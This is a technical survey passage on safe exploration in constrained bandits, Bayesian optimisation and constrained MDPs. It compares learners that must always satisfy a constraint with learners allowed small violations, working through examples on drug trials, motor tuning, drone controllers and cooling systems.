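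Both terms are averages over the random draws. V is defined with the worst possible loss function and the map that makes V smallest. The number κ sets how much loss a given amount of information can offset. If V is at most zero, safe play is either about as good as the proposal or informative enough to make up for the difference.

After 100 patients in the one-drug trial, the value of a lay between 0.39 and 0.61, the inner set ended at 0.41 and the outer set ended at 0.64. If the learning oracle proposes 0.64 and the learner gives 0.41, the extra loss is 0.23 and the width at 0.41 is about 0.09. With κ = 4, V is at most 0.23 − 4 × 0.09 = −0.13. As readings come in, the extra loss and the width shrink together, so V stays below zero. With treatments A and B, giving A instead of B adds 0.4 to the loss, and the width of A is zero because the doctors already know its score, so V is 0.4 in every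 round, whatever κ is.

The regret bound, which holds with high probability, is

regret ≤ (sum of V over all rounds) + κ·W + (regret of the learning oracle) + a term of order √T,

for whichever κ gives the lowest total. W bounds the sum of the widths and is the smallest value over α of

αT + 20·R·E/α.

The eluder dimension E limits how many different actions can remain uncertain. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the earlier ones never determine the value of the next to within an accuracy of α. For N functions it is at most N − 1, and for linear functions of d variables it is of order d·log(1/α). The best α makes W about 2√(20·R·E·T), which is of order d√T for linear constraints, up to logarithms.

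As for OSOCO, the proof first compares the action played with the proposal, then compares the proposal with the best safe action. By the definition of V, the extra loss in a round is at most V plus κ times the width. The widths add up to at most W because the width can exceed a given ε in at most (4R/ε² + 1)·E rounds.

If some map always keeps the extra loss below κ times the width, V drops out and the regret is of order κ√T. For linear constraints, the scaling map achieves this with

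κ = (steepest slope of a loss) × (size of the action set) / (slack of the zero action).

In the one-drug trial this gives 1 × 1/0.25 = 4, the value used above. This is where the factor of one over the slack enters the analysis. The property still holds if the linear score passes through a known increasing curve whose slope never gets close to zero, as in some models of how toxicity rises with dose.

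The learner doesn't need to know the right κ in advance. In each round it can start κ at √T and halve it as long as V stays negative. Sridharan and Yoo show that this ends within a factor of two of the right value. Finding the best map is harder because it requires solving a game against the worst loss function in every round. An explicit map such as scaling avoids this.

### A poor treatment that gives useful readings

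With finitely many actions, a strict learner needs an informative safe action. Sridharan and Yoo require that, whenever the inner set is smaller than the outer set, some action in the inner set has width at least some fixed Δ. Their map plays the widest safe action until the two sets agree and then follows the proposals. It achieves κ ≤ 2/Δ.

Suppose the trial also includes treatment C, a weaker treatment related to B, with a benefit of 0.3. The doctors know that C scores 0.10 if B is harmless and 0.20 if B is harmful, so C is safe either way. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, giving C to 22 patients shows which case applies, with an error probability of about 1% in each direction. If B turns out to be harmless, these patients miss 0.6 of benefit each and everyone after them gets B, so the strict learner loses 13 in total, compared with 4,000 without C.

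Treatment C is the only one of the three that helps a strict learner, even though it has the lowest benefit and less slack than A.

### What changes when violations are allowed

If the learner may break the constraint, it can drop the map and play the learning oracle's proposals directly. Sridharan and Yoo prove that its regret is then at most the learning oracle's regret, and its violation is at most W. Neither bound contains V.

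Every DOSLB proposal lies in the outer set, so the excess in each round is at most the width, and the widths add up to at most W. The published bound is for the net violation, but the argument applies to each round separately, so it also covers the total violation.

A strict learner can fail even when both oracles exist and the eluder dimension is small. In Sridharan and Yoo's example, actions are vectors, the losses are linear, and the constraint is f·a ≤ 0 for an unknown vector f of length at most 1. Every action except a = 0 breaks the constraint for some f, so zero is the only action known to be safe and the only one in the inner set. At zero the constraint value is 0 for every f, so the readings are pure noise and the inner set never grows.

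Suppose the actions form a disc of radius 1, the benefit is a₁, and the true constraint is a₂ ≤ 0. The best safe action is (1, 0), with a benefit of 1 per round. The strict learner stays at (0, 0), so its regret is 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. The relaxed learner has regret of order √T and total violation of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

The zero dose in the one-drug trial was just as uninformative, but it had slack, so the learner could move on to small doses that were also safe. Treatment A also has slack, but the learner can't use it because there are no actions between A and B. A strict learner generally needs both slack and a way to use it, unless one of its safe actions, like C, reveals enough about the others.

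A little slack may not be enough either. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any strict algorithm there is a linear problem on which the regret is at least

(1 − r)/(21·Γ²),

where r is the benefit of the known safe action and Γ is its slack. The theorem applies from about 22/Γ² rounds onward. If the slack shrinks like 1/√T as the horizon grows, this minimum is proportional to T. The constant is small, though. With r = 0.5 and a slack of 0.01, the theorem needs about 217,000 rounds and then guarantees a regret of only 238. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the square in the formula is necessary.

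### A safe set that cannot grow

Sridharan and Yoo also prove a converse to their regret bound. If, for some κ, the long-run average of V is at least c > 0, every strict learner has a regret of at least c·T. The theorem assumes the following:

- There are no contexts, and the loss function is the same in every round. The learner knows it, and also knows the loss of the best safe action.
- Every unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe action.
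- The constraint readings have standard normal noise.
- The eluder dimension is finite at every level of accuracy.

With a fixed, known loss, the learner only has to learn the constraint, so the linear regret comes entirely from having to stay safe.

The proof shows that there must be a set P of safe actions, each worse than the best safe action by at least c. Even a learner that knew the exact constraint value of every action in P could not certify any action outside P as safe. For treatments A and B, P contains only A, and c is 0.4.

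To find P, Sridharan and Yoo consider a learner that plays the best action in the inner set if its loss is within c of the optimum, and otherwise plays the widest action in the inner set. The first case never occurs, because it would push V below c, so the learner plays the widest action in every round. Since the eluder dimension is finite, the widths of all actions in the inner sets shrink to zero, and in the limit the learner knows the constraint exactly on every action it could ever certify. These actions form P, and knowing the constraint on them is not enough to certify any other action.

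Suppose any other strict learner is given P as its safe start. It knows at least as much as before, but no reading it can safely take will ever let it leave P, so it loses at least c in every round.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no rate when V shrinks over time. If V falls like T^(−1/4), for example, the upper bound on the regret is of order T^(3/4), which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds compared with 100 for √T. The theorem doesn't establish whether a strict learner could do better. It also doesn't give the number of rounds a learner needs to learn all it can from its safe actions.

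The proof also assumes that a strict learner plays only actions it can certify, but the strict guarantee doesn't require this, because it allows a small probability of failure. Suppose there are 1,000 new treatments with a benefit of 0.9 each, and the doctors know that at most one is harmful, but not which. The learner cannot certify any of them, so under the theorem its regret is linear. But a learner could pick one at random and give it to every patient. The probability of picking the harmful one is at most 0.1%, well within a permitted failure probability of 1%, and otherwise the regret is zero. This doesn't work with a single new treatment, because the learner can then choose only between B and nothing new.

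### Safe on average over a random choice

Randomizing helps a learner much more if the constraint applies to the probabilities of choosing each treatment instead of the treatment each patient receives. In the second half of their paper, Pacchiano and colleagues let the learner choose a policy in each round, meaning a probability for each arm. The average score under these probabilities must stay at or below the limit in every round, with high probability. A cautious round therefore cannot offset a later breach, as it can when only the net violation is counted.

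For separate arms, their algorithm computes upper confidence bounds on each arm's benefit and score. It then picks the probability of playing each arm to maximise the average upper bound on benefit while keeping the average upper bound on score within the limit. This is a small linear program that always has a solution mixing at most two arms, so the algorithm needs very little computation.

In the trial, B's score might be as high as 1 at the start. If the learner gives B with probability p, the constraint is

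0.05·(1 − p) + 1·p ≤ 0.25,

so p can be 0.21. About one patient in five gets B from the beginning, and each of them provides a reading of its side effects. As the upper bound on B's score falls, p rises. If the true score is 0.15, about 1,840 readings bring the upper bound below the limit (with the same confidence width as before). That takes roughly 2,650 patients, and after that everyone gets B. The regret is about 320, compared with 4,000 for the strict learner.

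The probability p now serves as the dose. It can take any value between 0 and 1, and the average score is linear in it, so the set of policies is star-convex even though the set of treatments is not. A policy that includes B also has a positive width, so V no longer has to be 0.4 in every round. Because averages are always linear in the probabilities, the method doesn't need linear scores. Pacchiano and colleagues extend it to general reward and cost functions, with a regret bound that depends on their eluder dimensions.

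The regret is of order (1 + (1 − r)/Γ)·√(KT) for K arms, up to logarithms, so a small slack still increases it. If A scored 0.249 instead of 0.05, the learner could initially give B to only about 13 in every 10,000 patients. The lower bound for policies contains the same 1/Γ² term as the lower bound for strict learners.

If B is harmful, this faster learning comes with harm to patients. With a true score of 0.75, the constraint permits p = 0.29 indefinitely, and the best policy uses the full 0.29 because B has the higher benefit. So the learner never stops giving B, even after its data have established that B scores three times the limit. The table gives rough figures for each learner over 10,000 patients, for each of the two possible scores of B.

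| Learner | Regret if B scores 0.15 | Patients given B if it scores 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,000 | 0 |
| Safe on average over its random choice | 320 | 2,400 |
| Relaxed | 0 | 74 |

The learner that is safe on average satisfies its own constraint in every round but gives the harmful treatment, B, to about thirty times as many patients as the relaxed learner does. The relaxed learner does better here because B is clearly harmful. If B scored 0.29, the relaxed learner would give it to nearly all 10,000 patients, but would exceed the limit by only 0.04 each time.

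A constraint on the average suits some applications better than it suits a drug trial. Pacchiano and colleagues describe a company that sends app notifications and wants to limit how many customers opt out. The company may well accept sending a few customers too many notifications if the overall opt-out rate stays low. When the limit has to hold for every action, a strict learner needs some way to judge untried actions from the ones it has tried, and a smooth constraint can provide one.

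## Tuning machines under a smooth unknown constraint

Many machines have settings that engineers must tune, such as the gains of a drone's controller or the fan speeds of a cooling system. Often no formula links the settings to performance or safety, so they have to run the machine and measure both. Each run takes time and causes wear, so they want to find good settings in as few runs as possible. Smoothness helps because similar settings tend to give similar results, so a measurement at one setting also gives information about nearby settings.

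The usual model for a smooth unknown function is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A kernel determines how strongly the values at two points correlate. Given the readings so far, the model assigns each setting a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near earlier readings and large far from them. The interval μ ± βσ replaces the confidence intervals in the linear problems and determines the inner and outer sets as before. Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to choose the next run.

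### SafeOpt step by step

The best-known strict method is SafeOpt, from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015). In the original version, the constraint applies to performance itself, which must never fall below a threshold h. The learner starts from a seed set of settings that it knows to be safe. It also knows a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much performance can change per unit of distance between settings. Each round runs as follows:

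1. The learner updates the confidence interval of every setting. It keeps only the overlap with earlier intervals, so the intervals can only shrink.
2. It expands the certified safe set. A new setting qualifies if some certified setting x has a lower bound that stays at or above h even after subtracting L times the distance between them.
3. It lists the possible expanders. These are certified settings where a reading as high as the upper bound would certify at least one new setting.
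4. It lists the possible maximisers, the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
5. It runs the machine at the setting with the widest interval on either list.

The list of expanders matters because the edge of the safe set often performs poorly, and a learner that tries only promising settings may never test it. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler strict rule that always picks the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum and had higher regret on average. (OSOCO needs no such list because it tests promising actions by scaling them down.)

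Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every run is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting whose performance is within ε of the best in its reachable set. This set starts as the seed set and grows by repeatedly adding every setting that a learner could certify as safe if it knew the performance in the current set to within ε, until nothing new qualifies. The theorem doesn't bound the regret summed over rounds, and it doesn't compare SafeOpt with safe settings outside the reachable set.

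The constants in the theorem are also too large to be practical. With a 5% failure probability, the formula for the interval multiplies σ by at least 363 in round 100. For noise of scale 0.1, ε = 0.1 and 1,250 reachable settings, the theorem needs more than a trillion rounds.

### A motor with two safe intervals

Suppose a motor can run at any speed from 0 to 10, its output equals its speed, and its vibration must not exceed 5. The vibration is about 2 far from any resonance and reaches 8 at the resonances, which are at speeds 5 and 10. At a distance u from a resonance, the extra vibration is 6·exp(−u²/2). The safe speeds are therefore 0 to 3.82 and 6.18 to 8.82, and the best safe speed is 8.82.

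The learner doesn't know this curve, but it knows that vibration changes by at most 4 per unit of speed. We assume exact readings to keep the arithmetic simple. The strict learner starts at speed 1, which it knows to be safe, and always moves to the highest speed it can prove safe. The relaxed learner always picks the highest speed that might be safe.

| Run | Strict: speed | Strict: vibration | Relaxed: speed | Relaxed: vibration |
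|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.03 | 9.25 | 6.53 |
| 3 | 2.49 | 2.26 | 8.87 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 3.14 | 8.83 | 5.02 |
| 5 | 3.64 | 4.39 | 8.82 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 3.80 | 4.91 | 8.82 | 5.00 |

The strict learner ends up at 3.82. To reach the upper interval, it would have to certify a step of 2.36 across the unsafe speeds, but it cannot certify a step longer than 3/4 because the vibration never drops below 2. SafeOpt would try the speeds in a different order, but it could not cross the gap either. The strict learner loses 5 units of output per run, or about 500 over 100 runs. This is a case of the linear regret that Sridharan and Yoo prove for safe sets that cannot grow. The relaxed learner finds the best safe speed with a total violation of about 4.7.

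The relaxed learner benefits here only because there is an upper interval. If the vibration stayed at 8 for all speeds above 5, the relaxed learner would move down from 10 in steps of 0.75 and reach 3.82 after a total violation of about 25. The strict learner would reach the same speed with no violation.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, derived the first sublinear regret bounds for a Gaussian process learner that stays safe in every round. Such a learner can be guaranteed sublinear regret against the best safe setting overall only under assumptions that exclude problems like the motor's.

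A strict learner can cross a gap if it can interrupt a run. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to do this for robots. It tries control policies outside the certified region, monitors the robot's state, and switches to a safe backup policy if necessary. Under suitable assumptions about the robot's dynamics, it finds the global optimum and avoids failures with high probability. This would work on the motor if vibration took several seconds to build up. The learner could then set the speed to 8 and return to a known safe speed if the vibration got too close to 5.

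### Searching the outer set with CONFIG

CONFIG, from *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), is the counterpart of DOSLB for Gaussian processes. It models the objective and each constraint separately. In every round, it runs the setting with the lowest plausible objective value among those that might satisfy all constraints. If there are no such settings, it reports that the problem has no solution. It doesn't need a starting setting known to be safe.

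As with DOSLB, as long as the confidence intervals hold, the chosen setting costs at most 2βσ more than the best safe one and exceeds each limit by at most 2βσ, with the β and σ of the function in question. Summed over T rounds, both the regret and the total violation of each constraint are at most

4β·√((T+2)·γ),

where γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much T readings can reveal about the function. Both bounds depend on the kernel. Here d is the number of settings to tune, and a higher ν means a smoother function.

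| Kernel | Order of regret and total violation |
|---|---|
| Linear | d·√T·log T |
| Squared exponential (very smooth) | √T·(log T)^(d+1) |
| Matérn | T^((2ν+3d)/(4ν+2d)), up to logarithms |

For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and two settings, the regret bound is of order T^0.9. With three settings it is of order T, so it no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks. Even for smoother functions, the bounds are too loose to be useful for typical tuning runs. If β corresponds to noise of scale 0.1, a function with values between −1 and 1, and γ = 10, the regret bound for 100 rounds is about 197, while the largest possible regret is 200.

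Xu and colleagues point out that CONFIG's regret bound is identical to a known bound for the same problem without constraints, so the constraint doesn't worsen the bound. Sharper results now exist for unconstrained problems. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, proves regret of order √T·log T for the squared exponential kernel when the unknown function is a random draw from the model. CONFIG's theorem instead covers any fixed function of limited complexity.

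There are also lower bounds. According to *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026), finding a point on a d-dimensional sphere that is within ε of the optimum takes at least on the order of

(σ²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε) / ln ln(B/ε))^d

readings, where σ is now the noise level and B limits the complexity of the function. With σ = B = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 2, that is about 91,000 readings, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for estimating a single number to that accuracy. The result concerns problems without constraints. A constraint that never binds leaves such a problem unchanged, so the bound applies to strict and relaxed learners alike and can't show what strictness adds.

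### SafeOpt on a flying quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) uses SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small commercial drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller had two gains, one for the position error and one for the velocity. In each experiment, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and the score penalised tracking errors and large control inputs. A controller counted as safe if its score stayed above a threshold, since unstable controllers typically score much worse.

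The learner could choose among 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. It started from a stable but poor controller and certified a combination as safe if its predicted score minus two standard deviations was above the threshold. This version of SafeOpt certifies combinations directly from the Gaussian process, so it doesn't need the constant L.

After 30 experiments (two and a half minutes of measured flight), the learner had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response. None of the combinations it tried was below the threshold. The first few were close to the starting gains, the next ones were further apart to expand the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with a combination that makes the drone unstable, but they didn't fly one.

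The start also needed slack. If the threshold equals the score of the starting controller, the learner can't certify any neighbouring gains. (The paper's formula sets the threshold at 95% of the starting controller's cost. As printed, this would make the starting controller itself unsafe, so the formula probably contains a slip.)

The safety guarantee depends on the model, so the experiment doesn't show that it holds in general. The width of the intervals must reflect an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures the function's size and roughness relative to the kernel. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that it is unclear how to derive such a bound in practice. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) refers to experiments in which invalid bounds led to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently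 ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as they rely on the norm.

Researchers have proposed two remedies. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* replaces the norm with a known noise limit and the constant L, which engineers can interpret more easily. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Its algorithm deliberately overestimates the norm and has a proof of safety.

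CONFIG relies on the same kind of norm bound, and Xu and colleagues set β to 3 in their experiments because the correct value is hard to obtain. If β is too small, CONFIG may miss the best setting and its bounds no longer hold. With the same error, a strict learner may certify a dangerous setting as safe and run the machine there.

### A violation budget for a cooling system

Some machines tolerate small breaches of a constraint. In air conditioners, for example, the refrigerant leaving the compressor must not get too hot, because high temperatures break down the oil and increase wear, but a brief, small excess does little harm. *VABO* (violation-aware Bayesian optimisation; Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives the learner a violation budget.

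VABO picks settings by constrained expected improvement, which multiplies the expected gain over the best safe setting so far by the probability that the new setting is safe. This rule was already popular but lacked convergence guarantees, a gap that *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* (2025) has since addressed. VABO also requires that, with high probability, the violation cost of the next run fit within a chosen share of the remaining budget.

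In the experiment, the cost was the square of the excess in kelvin. A budget of 10 allows a single excess of 3.2 K or 20 excesses of 0.7 K each, which add up to 14 K, the largest total possible over 20 runs. To stay within budget with 95% probability over 20 runs, each run may exceed it with a probability of only about 0.26%, so the predicted temperature must be at least 2.8 standard deviations below the highest temperature the budget allows. With a limit of 331 K, a standard deviation of 1 K and the full budget available, VABO can try settings with a predicted temperature of up to 331.4 K. Without a budget, it must stay below 328.2 K.

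A large enough budget can also get a learner across a gap. Suppose the strict learner in the motor example gets a budget for squared excesses and always picks the highest speed that is certain to keep it within that budget. With a budget of 10, it gets as far as speed 4.6, but by then it has used about 7. The remaining 3 is too little to go further, so it turns back and ends up at 3.82, the same speed as without a budget. With a budget of 30, it reaches the upper interval after four unsafe runs that use 19.

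Xu and colleagues tested VABO on a simulated cooling system modelled by 12,114 differential equations. The learner started from one known safe combination of settings and tuned the expansion valve position and the indoor and outdoor fan speeds to minimise power consumption. They compared VABO at budgets of 0, 10 and 20 with the strict method of Berkenkamp and colleagues and with a generic method that ignores the size of violations.

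With a budget of 10, VABO cut power consumption by about 9% within 20 steps, compared with the best initial safe settings. It improved much faster than the strict method and slightly faster than the generic one, and it kept its violations well under the budget. The generic method's violation cost rose to more than ten times the budget in its last few steps, because it moved the valve a long way while keeping the indoor fan slow. Raising the budget to 20 helped little more.

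Even with a violation budget of zero, VABO found better solutions faster than the strict method, so not all of its advantage came from breaking the limit. Xu and colleagues suggest that the strict method wastes runs on expanding the safe set, while VABO expands it only when this helps to reduce power consumption. Comparing VABO with a zero budget and with a positive one would measure the value of being allowed to break the limit, since everything else stays the same.

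### Head-to-head comparisons

Direct comparisons of strict and relaxed methods are rare, and mostly come from papers that introduce one of the methods. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies on real hardware and found no standard benchmark problems for the field. They have started a small collection of benchmarks.

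A comparison in *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) favours strict methods. A method that allows violations broke the safety requirement at every setting it tried, and its regret grew much faster than that of the paper's own strict method. But the comparison had only five trials, and the average regret of the two main strict methods differed by a factor of four (20 against 83), so the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of guarantee.

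Xu and colleagues tested CONFIG more broadly, on 48 random problems with 100 rounds each. SafeOpt had almost no violation, but its regret grew almost linearly because it could get stuck in a local optimum. CONFIG did about as well as constrained expected improvement on both regret and violation. On 50 other problems, no setting was safe, and CONFIG always detected this, after 16 rounds on average.

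SafeOpt performed best on two of six artificial test problems. According to Xu and colleagues, this happens when the best safe setting is in the same safe region as the starting point, because SafeOpt then finds it quickly while CONFIG explores elsewhere for many rounds.

In the last test, the learner tuned a heating controller in a simulated building to save energy without letting the room temperature stray too far from its target. Each run simulated one day. CONFIG found its best solution within 15 runs. SafeOpt was too cautious to find a comparable one, even though the researchers had used their knowledge of the building to choose a safe starting point for it. *What price to pay?* (2025) later used CONFIG to tune a more advanced building controller, partly because CONFIG has no penalty weights to set.

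## Reinforcement learning with strict and relaxed feasibility

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the problems so far, an action changes the situation the learner faces next as well as what it knows. Suppose a doctor treats each patient for ten weeks and chooses a dose every week. A high dose in week 1 may help at once but leave the patient too weak for any treatment in week 5.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

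A Markov decision process describes such a problem by its states (the patient's condition), its actions (the doses) and its transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the current state and action. Each action earns a reward. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost for each action and a limit on the expected total cost. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The learner wants the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that stay within the limit.

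In the example, an episode is one patient's treatment and lasts H = 10 weeks. Benefit and side effects are each scored between 0 and 1 every week, so each total lies between 0 and 10. The learner knows the limit of 5 but not the transition probabilities.

Researchers call the slack of the safest policy the Slater constant, ζ. If the limit on expected total cost is 5 and the safest treatment has an expected total of 4, then ζ = 1. The constant depends only on the problem, so it may be large even if the learner doesn't know any safe policy.

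Some results concern episodes that never end, where rewards and costs t weeks ahead are multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which replaces H and equals 10 when γ = 0.9.

### How many samples a safe policy takes

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied a learner with a simulator. The learner names any state and action, and the simulator draws the next state. After enough draws the learner must return a policy whose reward is, with high probability, within ε of the best. There are two versions of the task:

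- Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may exceed the limit by up to ε.
- Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all.

For S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithms, the number of samples is of order

relaxed: SA / ((1−γ)³·ε²)

strict: SA / ((1−γ)⁵·ζ²·ε²).

The first figure is what a learner needs with no constraint at all, so a constraint that may be missed by ε adds nothing. The second is larger by a factor of 1/((1−γ)ζ)². Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order as the second figure for small ε and γ close to 1, so no algorithm can remove the gap in that range. The T^(2/3) rate for strict learners under linear constraints, by contrast, was improved by a better algorithm.

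Their algorithm is the same for both versions except for how it shifts the constraint limit. It draws the same number of samples for every state and action, builds a model of the transitions from them, and solves the model with a primal-dual method. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the limit by 3ε/8. For strict feasibility, it tightens the limit by a small fraction of ε(1−γ)ζ. It returns a random mixture of all the policies it found while solving the model.

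The algorithm needs to know ζ, but it can estimate ζ to within a factor of two from an additional SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples, which is at most on the order of the number of samples the main task needs.

### Why strict feasibility needs more precision

Vaswani and colleagues explain the gap with a two-option problem. In terms of the ten-week treatment, a strong course has a benefit of 10 and a total cost of 5 + ζ, and a mild course has no benefit and a total cost of 5 − ζ. The best policy gives each course to half the patients, for an expected benefit of 5 and an expected cost of exactly 5.

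Suppose the learner knows everything except the cost of the mild course, and its readings only show that this cost is at most 0.1 above the true value. To be certain of staying within the limit, it has to assume the higher figure and give the strong course less often:

| Slack ζ | Share of patients on the strong course | Benefit lost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 47.4% | 0.26 |
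| 0.5 | 44.4% | 0.56 |

The same uncertainty of 0.1 reduces the reward eleven times as much when the slack is ten times smaller. When one course is just above the limit and the other just below it, the learner has to change the mixture a lot to gain a little safety, and every patient moved to the mild course loses 10. In general, an error of e in the cost lowers the reward by about e/(4(1−γ)ζ), so the learner has to know the cost to within about 4(1−γ)ζε to keep the loss below ε. The number of readings needed grows with the inverse square of this tolerance, which gives the factor 1/((1−γ)ζ)².

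A learner that may exceed the limit by 0.1 does not have this problem. It can plan with a limit of 5.05 and use its estimate without adjustment. If the estimate is 0.1 too high, the learner gives the strong course to exactly half the patients and loses nothing. If the estimate is 0.1 too low, the learner gives the strong course too often and exceeds the true limit, but by less than 0.1. Both statements hold for every value of the slack ζ, so ζ does not appear in the relaxed bound.

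### The problems behind the lower bound

With two courses of action, the learner could use all its samples to estimate the one number it is unsure of, so Vaswani and colleagues hide the important number among SA candidates in their lower bound.

Their problem has about S similar places, which the agent reaches through a branching path. At each place it chooses between two branches. One earns nothing and stays ζ below the limit. The other earns 1 per step for as long as the agent remains there, but exceeds the limit by an amount of order ζ. Each of A actions on this second branch gives some probability of remaining for another step, and remaining longer also lowers the total cost a little. In the base problem, a known reference action is very slightly better than all the others. In each variant, one of the SA other actions is very slightly better still.

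Counting only the reward of the branch itself, the hidden action improves the total by about ε(1−γ)ζ. But it also brings the earning branch slightly closer to the limit, so a policy can take that branch more often, and the gain grows to about ε. An algorithm that returns a nearly optimal safe policy for every variant must therefore recognise the hidden action wherever it is. Testing one candidate to precision ε(1−γ)ζ takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)³·(ε(1−γ)ζ)²) samples, and multiplying by the SA candidates gives the figure for strict feasibility.

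### Learning from episodes instead of a simulator

A doctor can't put a patient into an arbitrary condition to see what a dose does. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that only sees the states its own episodes lead to. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility, so the ratio is H²/ζ². For 20 patient conditions, 5 doses, H = 10 and ε = 1, and without constants or logarithms:

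| Slack ζ | Relaxed | Strict | Ratio H²/ζ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 4 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 40 million | 400 |

These are ratios of bounds for the hardest problems of each size, so a strict algorithm won't necessarily need 400 times as many patients in a particular trial.

For doses it has rarely tried in a given condition, the algorithm optimistically adds a bonus to the estimated benefit and subtracts one from the estimated side effects. It re-estimates the transitions only when the number of visits to some condition and dose has doubled, because a model that changed after every patient would depend too closely on the policies chosen from it for the proof to work. For strict feasibility it then tightens the limit by ζε/(2H), which is 0.05 for ζ = 1 and ε = 1. This lowers the benefit by at most ε/2 per patient, because the learner could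 make up the 0.05 by switching to the safest policy in 5% of episodes and would lose at most 10 in each. S-COLTS, the strict linear bandit method, moves back toward its safe action for the same reason.

For the strict case, Liu and colleagues adapt the lower bound for simulators rather than prove a new one. They replace 1/(1−γ) with H and argue that the bound also applies to learning from episodes, since anyone with a simulator could use it to generate episodes for an online algorithm.

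Much of the ratio's growth with treatment length comes from the units. A slack of 1 in a total of up to 10 is 0.1 per week, and H/ζ is one over the slack per week. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) measures reward and cost as long-run averages per step, so the factor is 1/ζ², which is again 4, 100 or 400 for an average slack of 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05. Its bounds are of order SA·M/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SA·M/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, where M measures how long the effects of the starting state last, including the time before the process settles down. The upper bounds depend on an assumption about how much the total reward varies.

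The lower bound combines two families of hard problems. In the first, every state remains reachable from the others, and the difficulty is the lasting influence of the start. This bound holds for every algorithm, including those that decide what to sample as they go. The second family covers the settling time, and its bound holds only for algorithms that sample every state and action equally often. A better sampling scheme might therefore need fewer samples in problems that take long to settle, but it could not avoid the factor 1/ζ² in the first family.

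The gap between the known strict and relaxed bounds widens when there are several limits. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator algorithm to d limits. Its relaxed bound grows in proportion to d and its strict bound to d³, so three limits would make the ratio between them 9 times larger. This extra gap may well come from the method of proof. The paper gives no lower bound in d, and it cites an earlier strict algorithm whose bound grows only in proportion to d but has one more factor of 1/(1−γ). If 1/(1−γ) is 10, the earlier bound is smaller for four or more limits.

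### A safe policy at the end is not safe learning

Strict feasibility applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. An algorithm can therefore break the limit while learning and still achieve strict feasibility, though it would not be a strict learner in the sense used so far. This hardly matters with a simulator, where breaking the limit harms nobody, but Liu and colleagues learn from real episodes, where it could.

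They do bound the violation during learning, but only the net violation, which in their proof equals the violation of the final policy. The final policy is a random choice among all the policies the algorithm used while learning, so its expected cost equals the average cost over the learning phase.

Suppose learning takes 10 million patients, the first 100,000 exceed the limit by 2 on average, and the rest stay below it by 0.0203 on average. The overall average is then just below the limit, so the returned policy counts as strictly feasible. Yet one future patient in a hundred would be treated with one of the early policies and exceed the limit by 2 on average. The theorem does not imply that learning goes this way, but it does not rule it out.

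### What the learner must know to be safe while learning

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total violation during learning, without letting slack in some episodes offset violations in others. An adversary chooses new losses for every episode, while the costs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The learner sees losses and costs only for the states it visits and the actions it takes there. T now counts episodes, and the constraint applies to the policy's expected total cost in each episode.

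They give three algorithms, which differ mainly in what the learner knows at the start. For a slack below 1, the bounds depend on T and the slack as follows:

| The learner knows | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| only that some policy satisfies the limits | √T | √T |
| that some policy has positive slack ρ | a constant of order 1/ρ⁴ | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ |
| a policy with positive slack, and its costs | none | √T/(slack of that policy)² |

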